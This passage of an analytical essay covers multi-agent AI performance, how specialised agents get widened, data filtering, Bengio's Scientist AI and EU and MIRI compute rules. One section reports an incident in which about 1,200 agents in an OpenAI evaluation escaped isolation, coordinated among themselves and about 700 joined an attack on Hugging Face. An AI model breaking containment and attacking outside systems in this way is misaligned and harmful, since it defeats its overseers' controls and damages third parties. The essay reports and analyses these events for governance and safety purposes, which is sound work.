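| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8 | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9 | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks in a computer terminal | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2 | −2% | −15% |
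| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39% | −70% |

Across all the groups and benchmarks, adding agents made almost no difference on average (−0.3 per cent). The effect depended on whether the work could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while others examined company filings and business operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A group gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were redundant, and the messages between the agents used up computing they needed for reasoning.

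Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and terminal tests. But in WorkBench, agents that debated improved on a single agent's score of 62.9 per cent, and the statistical effect behind the threshold was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. The result is plausible because a better agent leaves less room for improvement, but 45 per cent shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit.

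An orchestrator can help by checking other agents' work. Agents in centralised groups overlooked something established earlier in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 16 to 25 per cent for agents working alone. The paper also reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures create, not the increase in failed tasks. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

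Communication becomes expensive as a group grows. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of reasoning turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent averaged 7.2. With the study's average budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent could use about 670 tokens a turn, but ten agents would have about 30. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning suffers beyond three or four agents when the budget is fixed. Giving ten agents ten times the budget would allow about 300 tokens a turn, but the task would cost ten times as much.

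The best group size also depends on the model and the task. When Kim and colleagues tried groups of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. For building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination used more tokens than sharing the work saved. These results measure token use, so eight agents would not necessarily produce the best application.

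The agents in Kim and colleagues' main experiments were general models with different role instructions, not domain specialists. The researchers also tested 13 mixed-model teams on the web-search benchmark. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. However, these teams combined strong and weak models rather than models with different expertise, and Kim and colleagues leave teams of models fine-tuned for different domains to future work.

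### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger, unplanned group formed during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

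The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. They developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

The incident shows that agents can organise a common effort on a far larger scale than in Kim and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't show that they worked efficiently. Nobody ran a smaller group for comparison, and the leading coordinator noted too much duplicated effort. The investigators also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the evidence.

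It also does not show narrow specialists becoming general. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the main model was an internal OpenAI one and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The agents were therefore mostly copies of one general model working in a single field. The group passed part of Tomašev and colleagues' test by doing things its members could not do alone, but not across a wide range of subjects.

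Copies can search in parallel and share what they find, but they tend to have the same weaknesses. Suppose three agents can each solve half of a set of problems. If their successes are independent, together they will solve 87.5 per cent of the problems on average, and a good checker can pick out the right answers. If all three fail on the same problems, the group will solve only half. METR's repeated tests of GPT-5 suggest that copies are often closer to the second case, since many of the model's failures recurred on every run.

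Specialised agents with different strengths could cover more ground together, but they would need something to connect their work and identify tasks that none of them handles. A general model is the obvious candidate. Anyone who has one can also run several copies with different tools and instructions, which is probably an easier way to get broad capability than connecting narrow systems.

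## Whether a specialised agent can be kept specialised

A company can turn a billing agent into a contracts agent within days if the general model inside it already reads contracts well. The risk is that someone widens an agent like this after its safety tests and nobody tests it again. Tests of a billing agent might check whether it overcharges customers or reveals their bank details, but they would give little idea of how it would behave with access to a legal archive or a company's servers.

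### Who could widen an agent

The developer can change every part of an agent, including the model, and may widen it unintentionally through a routine upgrade. A customer usually can't retrain the model, but can often rewrite the instructions, connect more services and grant more permissions. If the customer runs the scaffold on its own computers, the developer may never find out about these changes.

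Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can do all of this and also retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that open models tend to lag only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so this applies to quite capable models.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scheme that could be used to record such changes. It grades an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. An agent at level 1 for generality has mastered one task, such as a single game. Level 2 covers a closely related set of tasks, such as board games, and level 3 covers several domains that call for different abilities. An agent at level 4 can handle most kinds of human cognitive task, and one at level 5 can handle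 them all.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude and ChatGPT have the same grade for generality, but Claude's tools and stronger reasoning raise its other three grades. Waymo's car is narrower than either, yet it has the highest grades for autonomy and efficacy because it drives itself through real traffic. A narrow agent is therefore not necessarily low-risk.

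The scheme is harder to apply to a billing agent that runs on a general model. The product might get a 1 or 2 for generality while its model gets at least a 3. A regulator who graded only the product would miss how easily its owner could widen it. Very different products built on the same model would get the same score if the regulator graded only the model. Recording both grades would show roughly how far each agent could be widened without retraining.

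Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, because new tools, added memory or a new setting can change an agent's profile even if its model stays the same. They leave open how much an agent must change before it counts as a different one.

Regular reassessment becomes difficult when there are very many agents. Salesforce, a business software company, aimed to deploy a billion by the end of 2025. Suppose companies run a million agents and have widened 100 of them dangerously. A monitor that detected all 100 but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would produce about 10,100 alerts, of which only about 1 in 100 would be real. Investigators would also need a record of what each agent was originally meant to do, and many changes happen inside private systems that outsiders cannot see. Checking agents one by one could also miss what a group of them can do together.

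### Why companies want broader agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition pushes AI towards autonomy. A tool AI, such as a map application that suggests a route, only answers questions and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, whereas an agent AI acts on its own. Under Amdahl's law, a human who must approve each trade limits how fast a trading system can run, so its owner has a strong reason to remove the human.

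A similar argument applies to breadth. A billing agent that must pass every contract question to a lawyer also causes delays, which its owner can remove by letting the agent read the contract. Gwern quotes a related argument from Nick Bostrom that a modern economy has far too many kinds of task for anyone to write special-purpose software for each, and that some tasks would change before the programmers had finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would avoid this problem, but it would need general intelligence.

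Bostrom's argument is somewhat weaker now that a developer can specialise a general model by writing a page of instructions. Developers can therefore afford to build thousands of narrow agents, though each still contains a general model.

Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from, as AlphaGo did through self-play. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. The same reasoning suggests that a general system can match a narrow one by sticking to one job. But this reasoning leaves out the computing required, and Gwern accepts that training an agent can take much more of it.

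Cost is the best argument for narrow systems. Suppose a general model costs 2p per invoice and a small specialised one costs 0.1p. A company that processes ten million invoices a month would save £190,000 a month with the specialised model, which could easily pay for training it, while a company that processes a thousand would save £19. Narrow models should therefore survive where volumes are very large, and general ones should be used for most smaller jobs. Drexler went further and expected narrow services to prevail overall on economic grounds.

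The claim that narrow systems are also better at their task is weaker. It still holds for AlphaFold, but general models overtook the specialists at the Mathematical Olympiad within a year. The spread of Claude Code to office work suggests that customers also want breadth. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies make AI more agentic because their users want it.

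### Restricting what an agent can do

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues, suggests making agents less dangerous by limiting their knowledge to one domain, reducing the range of actions they can take, or letting them plan only a short way ahead.

Limiting an agent's actions is the easiest of these. A billing agent with no connection to the contract archive can't read the contracts, however capable its model is. This protects well against accidents, but not against an owner who chooses to connect it. A developer that hosts the agent can refuse to allow certain tools, but anyone with open weights can attach any tool. The restriction also depends on the software that enforces it. In the Hugging Face incident, such software failed to keep OpenAI's agents isolated.

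A short planning horizon has similar weaknesses. An agent that starts afresh with each invoice can't pursue a plan over several weeks, but its owner can give it much of that ability by letting it keep notes.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also limit what the model knows. They often try to do this after its main training, but the suppressed abilities can often return. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it works better to remove the material before training, so that the model never learns it. The material they removed was text about biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

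Their filter first searched every document for terms on a list. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A small language model could then judge the rest by their content, which removed fewer harmless documents than the word search alone. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the data.

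The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of the removed knowledge, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. They still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, which is useful because companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents.

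The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt included it, so an agent that can search the internet might find what its model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, though they think good training material on such a subject would be expensive to produce. They tested only fairly small models, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

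Filtering is much less suited to keeping an agent in one field. O'Brien and colleagues removed one subject from a general model, whereas a developer who wanted a billing-only model would have to remove almost everything else. Even then, the model would need language and arithmetic to read an invoice, and it could use both to read a contract. Other researchers have found that filtering doesn't reliably prevent tendencies such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts because they come from a small share of documents. Planning and reasoning are probably more like the tendencies, because a model can learn them from many kinds of text.

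Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a company that builds on someone else's model can't do it. Filtering could help the few large developers keep knowledge of certain dangerous subjects out of general models, but it wouldn't stop a customer from giving a billing agent other office work.

### A general system that doesn't act

Bengio and colleagues' main proposal is to separate understanding from action by building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their own uncertainty. If asked whether a drug is likely to work, the system would give a probability and its reasons, but would not run a trial or order supplies.

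A Scientist AI could also supervise an agent that does act. Before a billing agent opened a new folder or sent a payment, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability was higher than its operators allowed. This could catch some attempts to use the agent outside its domain, if the agent's owner left the supervision on.

The same system could write the training data for a narrow agent. It might produce millions of invoices with correct decisions and explanations, and a developer could train a small model on these alone. The result would be much closer to AlphaGo than to today's billing agents, because it would contain no general model that someone could redirect. Some evidence suggests this can work. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which small models learned from a larger model's output on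 filtered data and robustly lacked the unwanted ability, but those models had at most 500 million weights. A model that had seen only invoices might also fail on an unusual one, such as one with a supplier's note that a flood had destroyed half the goods.

The Scientist AI would remain a general system. Bengio and colleagues plan safeguards, such as a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the real world, against goals that might emerge during training. They would also have to prevent anyone from deliberately connecting the system to a scaffold that acts on its predictions. A prediction of what a skilled negotiator would do next is most of a plan, and ordinary software could carry it out. The developer would therefore have to guard the weights closely, even if the system was safe when used as intended.

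### What EU law measures

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain which models count. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties took effect, and its website still offered the same version in May 2026.

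The guidelines begin with the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce certain kinds of output, such as text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model also poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties.

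A model can exceed 10²³ FLOP and still be exempt if it does only one kind of task. PYMNTS gives the examples of turning speech into text and text into speech, and DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds weather modelling. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is general enough.

A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission assumes it has when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company doesn't know how much computing the original used and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

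Suppose a law firm fine-tunes gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to review contracts. The original training took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The limit is a third of that, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the fine-tuning uses 1 per cent of the original computing, or 5 × 10²² FLOP, it is at about one thirty-third of the limit, so the firm doesn't become a provider of the model. OpenAI keeps the duties for the model, and the firm is responsible for the system it has built around it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

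If the firm could not estimate the computing used to train the original model, the limit would instead be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the same fine-tuning would exceed it. The firm would have to provide documentation, a summary of its training data and a copyright policy, but only for its own changes, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A firm that made a large enough change to a model with systemic risk would take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

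If the firm then deletes the instruction to discuss only contracts and gives the agent access to email and payroll, it widens the agent considerably without using any training compute, so the one-third rule doesn't apply. This is partly reasonable, because the law already treated the underlying model as general. Other parts of the Act regulate systems by their use, and the new tasks might bring additional duties. But the rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to retest the agent when it gains new permissions.

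OpenAI could make a much larger change without legally creating a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further training by the original developer always counts as part of the same model's life, so the one-third rule doesn't apply. The developer's existing duties continue.

A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making only small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". That aim is sensible, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model, as DeepSeek's inexpensive reinforcement learning showed. The Commission allows for case-by-case assessment, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

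### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits, partly by keeping leading AI chips in monitored facilities. This requirement would apply to any group of more than 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

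The outline of the agreement limits training by the amount of computing used, whatever the system's purpose. Many narrow systems would fall below the limits. AlphaFold 2 would need no approval, because its training took roughly a hundredth of the computing used for GPT-3, which was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero would need approval if Epoch AI's higher estimate of its training compute is right. A speech model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP could be exempt from the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but the MIRI limit would prohibit it unless the negotiators added an exception.

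The agreement is meant to preserve current, safe applications, so companies could probably keep widening agents that run on existing models. It would limit the capabilities of the next models, which matters more if an agent's abilities are limited by its model. But models would still improve as training became more efficient. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years' time would achieve as much as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

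### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would restrict AI more selectively, targeting systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *At the threshold*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he writes that only humans currently combine all three, and suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". AlphaFold is highly capable in its field but neither autonomous nor general, while Waymo's car is autonomous but narrow. Under this approach, making an already capable and autonomous agent general would move it into the most restricted group.

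One objection is that a system can be dangerous without having all three properties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that more limited systems can also be hard to control if companies deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. A narrow program that controlled a power grid would be one example. This is a good reason to keep other safety rules for narrow systems, but it doesn't undermine the case for extra restrictions on systems that combine all three properties.

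The approach would also be hard to enforce. Regulators would have to set a limit on each property, and changing an agent's scaffold could quickly raise its autonomy and breadth. Companies would have a strong incentive to stay just below the limits, since customers would pay most for agents that combined all three properties.

Aguirre considers the matter urgent because he thinks the path to AGI is "shockingly short and predictable". He lists 15 human capabilities that AI lacked in mid-2024 and estimates how developers will achieve each one. He gives a 10 per cent chance that scaling will be enough for planning, an 85 per cent chance that planning will require other known techniques, and a 5 per cent chance that it will require new ones. For learning and memory, his estimates are 5, 80 and 15 per cent. He concludes that existing or known techniques are well on the way to producing broadly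 superhuman intelligence.

Aguirre's own figures support "predictable" less than he suggests. He gives each capability a 5 to 30 per cent chance of requiring new techniques, leaving out sentience, which he doesn't think AI needs. Those chances add up to an expected 1.8 of the 14 remaining capabilities. If the 14 were independent, the chance that known techniques were enough for all of them would be only 14 per cent. Aguirre says they are not independent, and the chance could be as high as 70 per cent if the same obstacles affected all of them. He also doubts that AI needs every capability on the list to advance its own development, and one new technique might supply several.

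The path could still be short. If two new techniques were missing and researchers found one every two years on average, finding both would take about four years. Governments might need longer to negotiate an agreement like MIRI's and build the means to verify it.
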